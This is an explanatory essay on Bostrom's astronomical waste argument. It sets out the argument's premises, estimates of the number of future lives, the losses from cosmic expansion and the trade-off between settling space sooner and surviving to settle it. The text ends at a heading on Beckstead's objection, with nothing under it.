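# Astronomical Waste and Present Action: Whether the Size of the Far Future Should Change What We Do Now

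## The argument and the practical question it raises

Astronomical waste is the good that goes unrealised while the matter and energy of space lie unused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, introduced the term in his article *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He observed that stars are burning with nobody there to use their light, and that an advanced civilisation could use that energy to sustain happy lives. On his lowest estimate, each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives. He concluded that utilitarians, who hold that we ought to bring about as much wellbeing as possible, should put protecting humanity's future from catastrophe before every other cause.

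Some people have acted on that conclusion. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Nick Beckstead (2013) reported that a number of people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, gave Bostrom's argument as their main reason for ranking such catastrophes first. Many of them also believed that the best charities must be ones working mainly on those risks. Anyone with a budget to divide, for safety research, space technology or vaccines, say, can ask whether a number this large should change how they spend it.

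### Where the argument came from

Bostrom started from the astronomer Milan Ćirković's *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002), which is about physical eschatology, the branch of astrophysics that deals with the future of stars, galaxies and the universe as a whole. Ćirković thought that this subject might bear on policy for any civilisation that wanted to make the most of its future, although most people assume that it doesn't.

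To say what "the most" means, he counted observer-moments, which are short stretches of an observer's existence. Counting moments lets one compare a civilisation of short-lived people with one whose members live for thousands of years. The total over a civilisation's history is

Θ = ∫ N(t) σ(t) dt,

where N(t) is the number of observers at time t, σ(t) is the average density of their observer-moments, and the integral runs from the civilisation's beginning to its end. In an expanded version of the paper, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, he put forward the conjecture that intelligent communities tend to maximise Θ, other things being equal. He called its validity highly uncertain and used it as a working hypothesis.

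He then imagined a civilisation whose astronomers believe that their universe will let life go on for ever, so nobody is in a hurry. New observations show instead that the universe is dominated by a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that makes its expansion speed up. This creates a horizon beyond which no signal can ever pass, and a minimum temperature that limits how far living things can slow their metabolism to make their energy last. If this civilisation wants the largest Θ, it has to start expanding early. Ćirković thought that human astronomers were making a milder version of the same discovery. He estimated how much our own supercluster would lose from a century's delay, and warned that humanity might already have lost a substantial fraction of all its possible observer-moments by being too conservative about settling space.

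Mark Walker (2002), in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, announced Ćirković's paper and an early version of Bostrom's as the first two contributions to an online symposium of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Ćirković and Bostrom used the same calculation but drew nearly opposite lessons from it. Ćirković concluded that a civilisation should hurry if it has a certain goal. Bostrom replaced the goal with a moral theory, which made the result a claim about what people ought to do. He also made catastrophe his main point, whereas Ćirković had brought it in only as a reason to think his own estimate too low, since a civilisation that stays at home is more likely to perish.

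### The premises

Bostrom wrote his argument as continuous prose. Its steps are these:

1. With very advanced technology, the part of space that humanity can reach could sustain a vast number of worthwhile lives.
2. The value of those lives adds up, whenever people live them and however many other happy people there are.
3. So each year's delay in settling space forgoes an enormous amount of value.
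4. Never settling space at all would forgo far more than any delay that people could now cause or prevent.
5. So anyone who ought to maximise expected value should put reducing existential risk first.

The first premise is partly about physics and partly about how well future people would live. Bostrom thought the second part assumed little, because people commonly suppose that most lives are worth living even today, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably secure at least the minimum conditions for a good life. The exact number of lives did not matter to his argument, as long as it was huge.

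The second premise is what makes the figure of ten trillion lives morally significant. Bostrom allowed that part of what is good, such as diversity, might grow more slowly as the population rises. The conclusion would still hold so long as some significant part of the good kept adding up. It would also hold if future goods were discounted somewhat. He set aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people, which creates problems for any view that adds up value.

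The fourth premise depends on the fact that galaxies last billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically affect last years or decades.

A step is also missing between the fourth premise and the fifth, because a loss can be immense and still be one we can't prevent. Bostrom filled the gap with a conditional claim that if our actions have even the slightest effect on the probability of eventual settlement, that effect outweighs whatever they do to its timing. When Beckstead restated the argument, he made this step a separate premise, that some of our actions can be expected to reduce existential risk "in not-ridiculously-small ways". This adds to Bostrom's claim, since one can accept his conditional without believing that any project now seeking funding meets its condition.

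### Expected value, total utilitarianism and existential risk

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a lifeboat crew receives two distress calls and can answer only one. If the crew goes north, it will certainly save three people. If it goes south, it has a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people and will otherwise save nobody. The expected value of going north is three lives, and the expected value of going south is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 lives. A crew that maximises expected value therefore goes south, even though it has a nine-in-ten chance of saving nobody. Bostrom's argument relies on the same calculation, but with far more lives at stake and possibly a far smaller chance of saving them.

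Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, including the wellbeing of people who exist only because of what we do. On this view, it is therefore a loss when a happy person never comes into existence. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which disputes Bostrom's conclusion, describes the people he was addressing as risk-neutral totalist utilitarians. Someone who is risk-neutral values a gamble at its expected value. A totalist ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them. A utilitarian thinks that what one ought to do depends only on how good the outcomes are, with no further rules about rights or promises.

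Bostrom hoped to reach a wider audience than this. His argument also applies to someone who cares little for pleasure but values close relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, provided that these goods add up across people and times. He defended a modified conclusion for people who hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. He said that views mixing utilitarian and other principles might or might not lead to the same conclusion. Later discussion has mostly kept to these kinds of views. Beckstead says explicitly that he assumes an impartial standpoint and sets aside duties, virtues and justice. In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) still remarks that others have said less about what concern for the far future involves on a deontological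 view, which gives duties and rights a weight of their own.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A totalitarian world government that nobody ever managed to remove would count as such a loss, even if billions of people went on living under it. Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risks "priority number one, two, three and four". In later work he proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, under which anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

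### Loss by delay and loss by failure

In the 2003 article, "astronomical waste" means what we lose while space remains unsettled. Many later writers use the phrase for what we would lose if nobody ever settled it. Carl Shulman, for instance, wrote of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid made humanity extinct. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, describes this second meaning as the usual one when people cite the idea in support of longtermism, and suggests calling it "astronomical stakes".

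Ten trillion lives a second is the rate of loss from delaying the settlement of space. The loss from failure is a total, accumulated over however long the settlement would have lasted. Quoting the rate to show how bad extinction would be therefore uses the wrong quantity, and the rate taken alone favours haste over caution. Bostrom used the rate to show how much is at stake, but he based his conclusion about risk on the total.

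### When a large number changes a choice

Even a correct estimate of the number of future lives may not change what we ought to do now. The estimate has a normative implication for a choice if replacing it with a modest figure, such as the number of lives in the next few generations, would change what we ought to choose.

Suppose a foundation can either buy vaccines certain to save 1,000 lives or fund a project that lowers the probability of human extinction by p. A modest figure for the number of lives at stake is 30 billion, which represents people now alive and the next few generations. A large figure is 10¹⁶, which on Bostrom's lowest estimate is the number of lives lost through about 15 minutes of delay. If only expected lives count, the project is better whenever p times the number of lives at stake exceeds 1,000.

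| Fall in the probability of extinction | Expected lives on the modest figure | Expected lives on the large figure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 30,000 | 10 billion | The project, on either figure |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 10 million | Vaccines on the modest figure, the project on the large one |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.00003 | 10 | Vaccines, on either figure |

The size of the far future makes a difference only in the middle row. More generally, let s be the number of lives the safe option saves, n the modest figure and N the large one. Using N instead of n changes the choice when p lies between s/N and s/n, which here means between one in ten trillion and roughly one in thirty million. Raising N lowers the bottom of this range but leaves the top unchanged, so the size of the future doesn't affect the choice when a project is already the better option on the modest figure.

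"Choice" has to include how much to spend. The modest figure might be enough to justify giving a project its first million, while only the large one justifies the hundredth million. The estimate would then affect the size of the grant but not whether to make one.

Björn Lundgren and Karolina Kudlek make a similar point against longtermists in *What we owe (to) the present* (2024). According to a forum post about the paper, *Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making*, their challenge is that the right decision in longtermists' examples stays the same if one disregards the far future. People could see that abolishing slavery was right without thinking about the distant future. Whether the same holds for spending on existential risk depends on the figures for particular projects.

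Someone can believe that a person born a million years from now counts for as much as a person alive today and still find that every choice she faces belongs in the top or the bottom row. She can even accept strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our present choices, and remain unsure what to do about it. Beckstead held roughly this position in 2013. He believed that what matters most about our actions is their effect on humanity's long-term potential, but he thought the practical implications were very uncertain. Greaves and Tarsney draw a related distinction in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They hold that the standard arguments establish a minimal form of longtermism but not the more expansive view that long-run effects determine the value of our options in nearly every choice. A foundation or a ministry therefore has to apply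 the test to its own options.

### Where the inference can fail

The inference from a very large number to a present duty takes several steps, and it fails if any one of them fails.

- The number may be far too high, if travel between the stars proves impossible or other civilisations have got there first.
- A large number may not tell us whether to seek faster settlement, a better chance of survival, or better lives for whoever comes later.
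- The value of lives may not add up in the way the argument needs, or it may be no loss to anyone if possible people never exist.
- We may have no duty to bring about the best outcome, particularly at the expense of people alive now.
- Nothing we can do today may change the probability of a good future by more than a trace, or the change may fade long before it could matter.
- A speculative estimate multiplied by a tiny probability may deserve less weight than the product suggests.
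- We may be unable to tell whether an act will make the far future better or worse.
- The act may already be worth its cost for the sake of people now alive and their grandchildren, so that the large number adds nothing to the case for it.

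## How the size of the future is estimated

Bostrom's 2003 article gives two estimates, ten trillion lives a second and about 10²⁹ lives a second. The higher one counts minds that run on computers. He got both by multiplying a few round numbers, which a reader can check one at a time.

### Bostrom's calculation

Ćirković estimated that a century's delay would lose 10⁴⁶ potential lives or more, based on the rate at which entropy increases, which is roughly the rate at which energy becomes unusable. Bostrom based his estimate on the number of stars instead, because Ćirković's figure assumes that a civilisation could use all of that energy, and no known technology comes close.

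Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster to contain 10¹³ stars. He supposed that a civilisation could build a planet-sized computer around each star, using the star's energy to perform 10⁴² operations per second. Together, these computers would perform 10¹³ × 10⁴² = 10⁵⁵ operations per second. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, and simulating enough of its surroundings takes little more, they could run 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts a century, that is 10³⁸ lives per century.

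Bostrom also gave an estimate for biological humans, for anyone who doubts that a person could exist in a computer. If about 10¹⁰ people, roughly the Earth's present population, could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people.

A century lasts about 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds, so the two versions give 3.2 × 10²⁸ digital lives per second and 3.2 × 10¹³ biological ones. Bostrom rounded the digital figure up to "about 10²⁹" and the biological figure down to "over 10¹³". Each published figure is therefore off by a factor of about three, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

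| Input | Value | Basis | Lives per century if the value is a thousand times less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | Measured, roughly | 10³⁵ digital or 10²⁰ biological |
| Operations per second from one star | 10⁴² | Engineered on paper | 10³⁵ digital |
| Operations per second for one mind | 10¹⁷ | Guessed | 10³⁵ digital |
| People living around one star | 10¹⁰ | Guessed | 10²⁰ biological |

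Even if each of the three digital inputs is wrong by a factor of a thousand in the direction that lowers the total, the estimate is still 10²⁹ lives per century. The figure of 10⁴² comes from an unpublished manuscript by R. J. Bradbury on computers built around stars. The figure of 10¹⁷ is near the top of the estimates Bostrom cites, so a better estimate might be lower, which would raise the total.

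We can check the digital estimate by counting energy instead of operations, as Newberry (2021) did in *How many lives does the future hold?*. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If minds on computers needed the same power and could use 1% of the Sun's output, about 10²³ of them could run at once. The Sun's full output could run about 10²⁵, the same number that Bostrom's inputs give for a single star (10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷). So Bostrom's estimate doesn't require minds more energy-efficient than human brains, but it does require a civilisation to capture nearly all the light of every star.

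The number of people per star is much less certain. Newberry pointed out that the Sun puts out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth. If people lived in artificial habitats and used all of it, the Solar System could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ people. If they could live only on planets like ours, the average would be far lower. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) cite an estimate of at least 250 million rocky planets in the habitable zones of the Milky Way, which has between 100 and 400 billion stars, or about one such planet for every thousand stars. With ten billion people on each planet, the average is 10⁷ per star. On this assumption, the biological version of Bostrom's estimate, which he called his most conservative, is a thousand times too high.

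### Later estimates

Most later estimates are totals rather than rates. Over a billion years (ten million centuries), Bostrom's rates add up to 10³⁰ biological lives or 10⁴⁵ digital ones.

| Source | Future considered | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Virgo Supercluster for a billion years | 10³⁰ biological or 10⁴⁵ digital |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Earth for a billion years, with a billion lives per century | 10¹⁶ |
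| Bostrom, 2014 | All the stars within reach, with a billion biological lives per century around each | 10³⁵ biological or 10⁵⁸ digital |
| Newberry | Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ biological or 10¹⁸ digital |
| Newberry | Solar System for billions of years | 10²⁷ biological or 10³⁰ digital |
| Newberry | Milky Way for trillions of years | 10³⁶ biological or 10⁴⁵ digital |
| Newberry | Billions of galaxies for trillions of years | 10⁴⁵ biological or 10⁵⁴ digital |
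| Greaves and MacAskill, main estimate | Average over all possible futures | 10²⁴ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low estimate | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System | 10¹⁸ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, restricted estimate | Earth only, with no digital minds | 10¹⁴ |

Most of these figures describe one particular future and don't account for how likely it is. To make a decision, we also need the expected number of lives. Greaves and MacAskill show that pessimism lowers this number less than one might think. A 50% chance that nobody comes after us only halves it. But if we start from ten billion lives per century for a million years, adding a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years raises the expected number a hundredfold.

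The largest future that one takes seriously therefore determines the estimate. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives to the estimate, whatever one thinks about the smaller scenarios. They chose 10²⁴ because they thought any reasonable estimate would exceed it, and added the lower estimates so that their case would not rest entirely on small probabilities of speculative futures. The restricted estimate still depends on humanity lasting a long time. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same 10¹⁴ from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion lives per century.

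Newberry put the expected total at about 10³⁰ lives. That is hard to reconcile with his own scenarios, since a one-in-a-million chance of filling the Milky Way would contribute 10³⁰ biological lives by itself. He also reported that an extremely sceptical reader, who gives the Solar System one chance in 10,000 and anything larger no chance at all, should expect 10²⁸ lives, but multiplying his inputs gives about 10²³. Newberry called the report a working draft that probably contained errors. His figure for an Earthbound future is better supported, because it is based on the lifespans of species and on population projections.

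### How much cosmic expansion takes away

The universe is expanding ever faster, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that a light signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those we can observe, and they contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), a review of cosmology, puts this limit at a redshift of about 1.8, where light reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

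Each year the reachable region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume, or roughly three galaxies. A delay of a million years would put 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, a delay of 100 million years 2%, and a delay of a billion years 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be reachable.

Three galaxies a year is an immense loss in absolute terms, but Ord thought the proportion matters more. Waiting a year would be worth it if it raised either the chance of surviving until departure or the speed of the ships by one part in 5 billion. Speed matters far more than any delay now under discussion. The volume that ships can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so at a tenth of the speed of light they could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at close to the speed of light.

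The Virgo Supercluster is close by on this scale. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), expansion will probably separate the Local Group from it within 100 billion years. The losses in Bostrom's calculation therefore come almost entirely from stars burning unused rather than from expansion. But the starlight lost before a civilisation arrived would be insignificant if that civilisation learned to draw energy from matter falling into black holes. According to Ord, such matter can release 5.7% of its mass as light, whereas stars radiate less than 0.1% of theirs.

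Waiting could even increase the number of digital lives, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years the same energy might in principle support a trillion times as much computation, though Ord warned that hardware may not work at such temperatures and that other physicists have questioned the idea. If the idea is right, a civilisation building digital minds would save most of its energy for later. Bostrom's rate would then greatly overstate the loss from a second's delay, even if his estimate of the supercluster's capacity were correct.

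All of these limits assume that a cosmological constant drives the expansion, which is the standard view but not settled. Heyl, in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, showed that the limits depend strongly on the nature of dark energy, whatever makes the expansion speed up. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 for a cosmological constant. If w were −1/3 or higher, there would be no limit to how far a traveller could eventually go.

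### What could shrink the figure

**Digital minds might not be conscious.** In that case the 10³⁸ lives would contain no experience and, on most views, no wellbeing. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow a computer to be conscious. Someone who doubts this can't simply use the estimate for biological lives instead, because a civilisation might fill the supercluster with unconscious machines and leave no room for people. Still, doubt has little effect on the expected number unless it is close to certainty. Someone who gives digital consciousness a 10% chance should divide the digital total by ten, which leaves 10³⁷.

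**Travel between the stars might be impossible.** If humanity could not settle beyond the Solar System, Bostrom's figures would shrink by a factor of 10¹³, to 10²⁵ digital lives per century or 10¹⁰ biological ones, about as many people as the Earth holds now. Newberry thought it overconfident to rule out interstellar travel, since the Voyager probes have already left the Solar System with weaker propulsion than current technology allows. But leaving the Solar System is far easier than reaching another star and settling there. Ord noted that a ship crossing between groups of galaxies would have to work for millions of years and then slow down at its destination, and he thought this would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. If ships could cross the Milky Way but go no further, the figures would shrink much less, because our galaxy has about a hundredth of the supercluster's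 stars.

If computers can run 10³⁸ human lives per century, some of those lives could re-create our own period, and we might be living in such a simulation. Brian Tomasik has raised this possibility as a reason to give the far future less weight. People in a simulation can't settle real galaxies, and whoever runs it may switch it off at any time.

Suppose that N future lives depend on a choice made by one person, and that M simulated copies of her face what looks like the same choice. If she can't tell whether she is the original, she has a 1/(M + 1) chance of being the original, and she should expect about N/M lives to depend on what she does. M may grow with N. If the future civilisation makes one copy of her for every 10²⁰ lives it runs, then N/M is 10²⁰ however large N becomes. Past a certain size, a bigger future would no longer raise the stakes of her decision.

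Nobody knows how many copies anyone would make, and if nobody would make any, the discount disappears. The discount also applies only if simulated people are conscious. Someone who believes that digital minds cannot be conscious can't use the figure of 10³⁸, but she also has no reason to suspect that she is simulated.

A related worry is the Doomsday Argument, which Newberry attributes to the physicist Brandon Carter. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so if there will be 10³⁰ in all, we are among the very earliest. Someone who reasons as if she were a random draw from all the people who ever live should find this surprising and lower her estimate of the total. Newberry replied that this method of reasoning is disputed. If she instead reasons as if she were a random draw from all possible people, a larger population is more likely to include her, which exactly cancels the first effect.

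**Other civilisations might use the same resources.** Bostrom conceded in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have settled it first. A 2025 forum post, *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, gives a best guess that if humanity never left Earth, 84% of the resources it would have settled would go to others.

The method averages over possible densities of spacefaring civilisations, D. Let P(D) be the probability of a density, W(D) a weight for how much our decisions matter in worlds of that density, and L(D) the share of humanity's potential resources that nobody would claim if humanity were absent. The share that others recover is

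R = 1 − ∫ P(D) W(D) L(D) dD ÷ ∫ P(D) W(D) dD.

The post estimates about 84%, based on an existing graph rather than a new simulation. Measuring areas on the graph, which Tristan Cook published in 2022, gave an average loss of about 16%. An older model by Finnveden gave a more cautious 64%.

The result depends heavily on the weights, which depend on a theory of rational choice. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, so our decisions matter most in worlds where our descendants have space to themselves, and these empty worlds dominate the average. The recovered share is then at most 50% on Cook's model and 1% on Finnveden's. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act is evidence for. In a large enough universe there may be exact copies of us, and our choice is evidence that they choose the same way. There are more copies where civilisations are more common, up to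 the point where we would expect to have seen aliens by now. This gives more weight to worlds where others would take our place, which is how the author reaches 84%.

If unused resources decay before a later civilisation reaches them, the post's rough correction lowers the estimate from 84% to about 79%. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after our extinction, which could raise it. Most importantly, the estimate measures resources rather than value, and other civilisations might do more good with a galaxy than we would, or much less. The post leaves that question open.

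Even taken at face value, the 84% figure reduces the stakes only about sixfold, from 10³⁸ to 1.6 × 10³⁷. In Finnveden's model, humanity also settles just 5% of the universe it could reach, because others get to the rest first. Without us, 36% of that 5% would go unused, which is 1.8% of the reachable universe. Of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, 1.8% is about 360 million, still far more than there are in the supercluster Bostrom used for his calculation.

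### Which conclusions need the large figure

Greaves and MacAskill compared spending to reduce three dangers with buying malaria bednets, which saves about 0.025 lives per $100. The table gives their estimates of lives saved per $100 for different expected numbers of future lives. The last column shows their figures scaled down to a future of 10¹² lives, or ten billion per century for 10,000 years.

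| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 0.0000003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 1 |

At 10¹² future lives, only the spending on AI still does better than bednets, and it would do so down to about 25 billion, which is only a few generations. But Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI estimate, which assumes that a billion dollars would lower the probability of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point. The estimate for asteroid spending has much better evidence, but that spending needs about 10¹⁷ future lives to match bednets.

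None of these comparisons depends on the 10³⁸ figure. Using it instead of 10²⁴ changes the answer only for projects where $100 lowers the probability of extinction by less than about one in 4 × 10²⁵, which is too little to beat bednets at 10²⁴. Bostrom's claim that even the slightest effect on that probability should take priority includes these projects, so it depends on totals on the order of 10³⁸ and on a willingness to act on such tiny probabilities.

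Bostrom's claim that bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity would easily hold even at the biological estimate of ten trillion lives per second. But if the future held only 10¹² lives spread over 10,000 years, a second would be worth only about three lives. Even then, extinction would be about a hundred times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, and reducing its probability by one in a million would be worth a million lives.

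Bostrom's preference for safety over speed depends on how long the future lasts, not on the number of lives per century. If each star could support twice as many people, losing a year and losing the whole future would both mean twice as many lives lost. If the end date is fixed, a year's delay loses one part in 10,000 of a 10,000-year future, and one part in a billion of a billion-year future.

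## Speed, survival or a better outcome

If the future could be as large as these estimates imply, and the value of the lives in it can be summed, there are three ways to increase the total. We can start using the resources of space sooner, raise the probability that anyone ever uses them, or make the civilisation that uses them better. Bostrom compared the first two in 2003 but said little about the third, which is central to later critics' case against him.

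### How much delay extra safety is worth

Let p be the probability that humanity survives to settle space, T the number of years for which the settlement could last, and v the value it produces each year. The expected value of the future is then pvT. Now suppose that a precaution raises the probability of survival by Δp but delays settlement by d years, while the end date stays the same. The expected value becomes (p + Δp)v(T − d). The longest delay worth accepting is the one that makes the two expressions equal:

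d = ΔpT/(p + Δp), or roughly ΔpT/p when Δp is small.

The value per year cancels out. If T is a billion years and p is near 1, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth a delay of 10 million years, which is about the figure Bostrom gave without showing the calculation. People who are more pessimistic about survival should accept a longer delay for the same increase, because it improves our chances by a larger proportion. If p were only 0.5, for example, it would be worth a delay of nearly 20 million years.

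By the same formula, settling space a year sooner adds one part in T to the value of the future, so it is a net loss if it lowers the probability of survival by more than p/T. The table uses a value of p near 1.

| Usable future | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point of survival | Added risk that cancels a one-year speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1 in a million |
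| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 in a billion |

Consider a regulator who thinks that a new technology has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that five more years of testing would lower this to 0.9%. Testing reduces the risk by one in a thousand, so it is worth the wait if the future would last more than about 5,000 years. She doesn't need a billion years to reach that conclusion, though she does need more than the next few generations. (If she cared mainly about people alive now, who may die before the benefits arrive, she would have a stronger reason to hurry.)

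### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

The formula has separate terms for delay and risk, but a single decision usually changes both. If the future is long, almost any effect of a one-year speed-up on risk will outweigh the year gained. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument therefore has to ask whether faster growth makes catastrophe more or less likely.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of danger in a model of restraint in AI development. State hazard is the danger of living with a given level of technology, and step hazard is the danger of moving rapidly from one level to the next. During a pause, the step hazard stops, while the state hazard continues but gradually falls as people learn more about safety. In the model's baseline, unpaced development has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe, and each kind of hazard contributes half of the cumulative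 hazard, H. Because the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, removing either half would lower it from 75% to 50%. These percentages follow from the model's parameter values, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that humanity has to pass through a series of technological levels before reaching a safe one, and that it moves at g levels per year, so it spends 1/g years at each level. If the state hazard is h per year, it contributes h/g at each level, so doubling the speed halves that contribution. If the step hazard per year is proportional to speed, at kg, it contributes kg × 1/g = k at any speed. Speed therefore raises the total risk only if the step hazard per year grows faster than speed. If it grows with the square of speed, at kg², the total at each level is h/g + kg, which is lowest when g = √(h/k). The safest speed is zero only if standing still carries no risk (h = 0).

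*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a fuller economic model. It finds that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster development raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk.

Their second reason for expecting growth to reduce risk is that it makes people richer. An extra unit of consumption matters less to a rich society than to a poor one, while survival matters more, so a rich society is willing to give up more for safety. Risk might then rise in the early stages of growth and fall later, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the equation that Aschenbrenner and Trammell use for the yearly hazard, m:

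m = m̃ Cᵋ xᵝ.

Here m̃ is a constant, C is consumption, and 1 − x is the share of output that society gives up to reduce existential risk. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to C and x, respectively. If ε is 1 and β is 2, doubling consumption doubles the hazard when x stays the same. To keep the hazard constant, x must fall by about 30%, which for a society that had spent nothing on safety means spending about 30% of its output on it. If x falls further, the hazard declines even as consumption doubles.

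In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) name two exceptions. Acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough, or if acceleration is itself dangerous. Both are plausible, since a government can't spend money to reduce a risk it hasn't noticed, and competing firms may not behave like a single careful planner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival date forward, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on which side of a cutoff the industry is on.

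Safety research may also take a fixed number of calendar years, however fast everything else moves. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of this research multiplies the hazard at every later level by 0.36. A civilisation that moves quickly through the levels has done less of the research when it reaches each one, which works against the benefit of spending less time there.

David Thorstad objected to the first version of the growth model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, existential risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from advances in technology. A society could choose to consume less and still face the same danger from the technology it knows how to build. The objection weakens the argument from wealth more than the argument from time, because a society that must pass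 through a dangerous period is better off getting through it quickly, whatever the source of the danger.

### Estimates for science

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, compared the benefits of faster science with one danger, that advances in biology will let more people engineer deadly viruses. In his preferred model, the benefits are large enough that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

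To estimate the danger, he used forecasts from 170 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Half were subject experts and half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, and the median expert gave about 10%.

Faster science is still worth having if civilisation would survive the worst of these pandemics. The new dangers would have to raise annual mortality by roughly 0.15% to cancel the benefits, and the forecasts imply much less than that. The answer is far less clear if extinction is possible, because the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do, by Clancy's calculation. In one version of his model, faster science is a net loss on the experts' figures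 if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. The future would have to be worth far more than that for the superforecasters' figures to give the same result.

If the expected loss is the probability of extinction multiplied by the value of the future, a risk 140 times lower raises the threshold from 100 years to at least 14,000. A billion-year future is well above both. The size of the future therefore affects the decision here, although it often doesn't in other cases. Someone who trusts the superforecasters should want faster science if they plan for the next thousand years, but should worry about it if they accept Bostrom's estimate.

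Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters' figures. He also considered whether science might eventually end the dangerous period, in which case speeding up science could leave us less exposed. But he pointed out that the defences might come from AI companies working largely outside academic science. In that case, a grant that accelerates biology would bring the weapons sooner but not the defences.

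### When progress brings the end forward

The break-even formula also assumes a fixed end date. Ord examines that assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), where he asks what we would gain if every kind of progress came a year earlier. If q(t) is the quality of life at time t, the value of the future is the area under the curve q(t) up to the end of humanity.

If the end comes on a fixed date, because the Sun burns out or an asteroid hits, speeding up progress by a year means we skip a year at today's quality and get an extra year at the final quality. The gain is roughly q(T) − q(0), which is large if life keeps improving. But progress might itself bring about the end, for instance by leading to an invention that soon destroys us. In that case the end also comes a year sooner, so we lose a year at today's quality and gain no extra year later. The total is then smaller, even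 though people have better lives at each date until the end.

Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he says he is not arguing against progress. He argues that historical evidence of rising living standards can't settle the matter, because it isn't evidence about how humanity will end. If e is the probability that progress determines the end date, the expected gain from a one-year advance is about (1 − e)q(T) − q(0). When the final quality is ten times today's, the advance is worthwhile unless e is above 90%. If q includes the number of people alive, and humanity might one day fill a supercluster, q(T) is so large that even a small chance of a fixed end date makes the advance worthwhile. The gain is still at most one year at the final level, so an added risk of one in a billion would cancel it in a billion-year future.

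One way to avoid the problem is to advance some kinds of progress and hold back others, which Ord calls differential progress. He notes an uncomfortable implication for people who favour progress in general: if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the rest must be worse than advancing everything. The rest may include much of technology and economic growth.

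Clancy reports that in 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann thought any separation of useful technology from harmful technology would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that a few years of separation might be quite valuable if transformative AI is close. The break-even formula clearly supports this, since even a brief separation is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by a few parts in a billion.

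### Beckstead's objection

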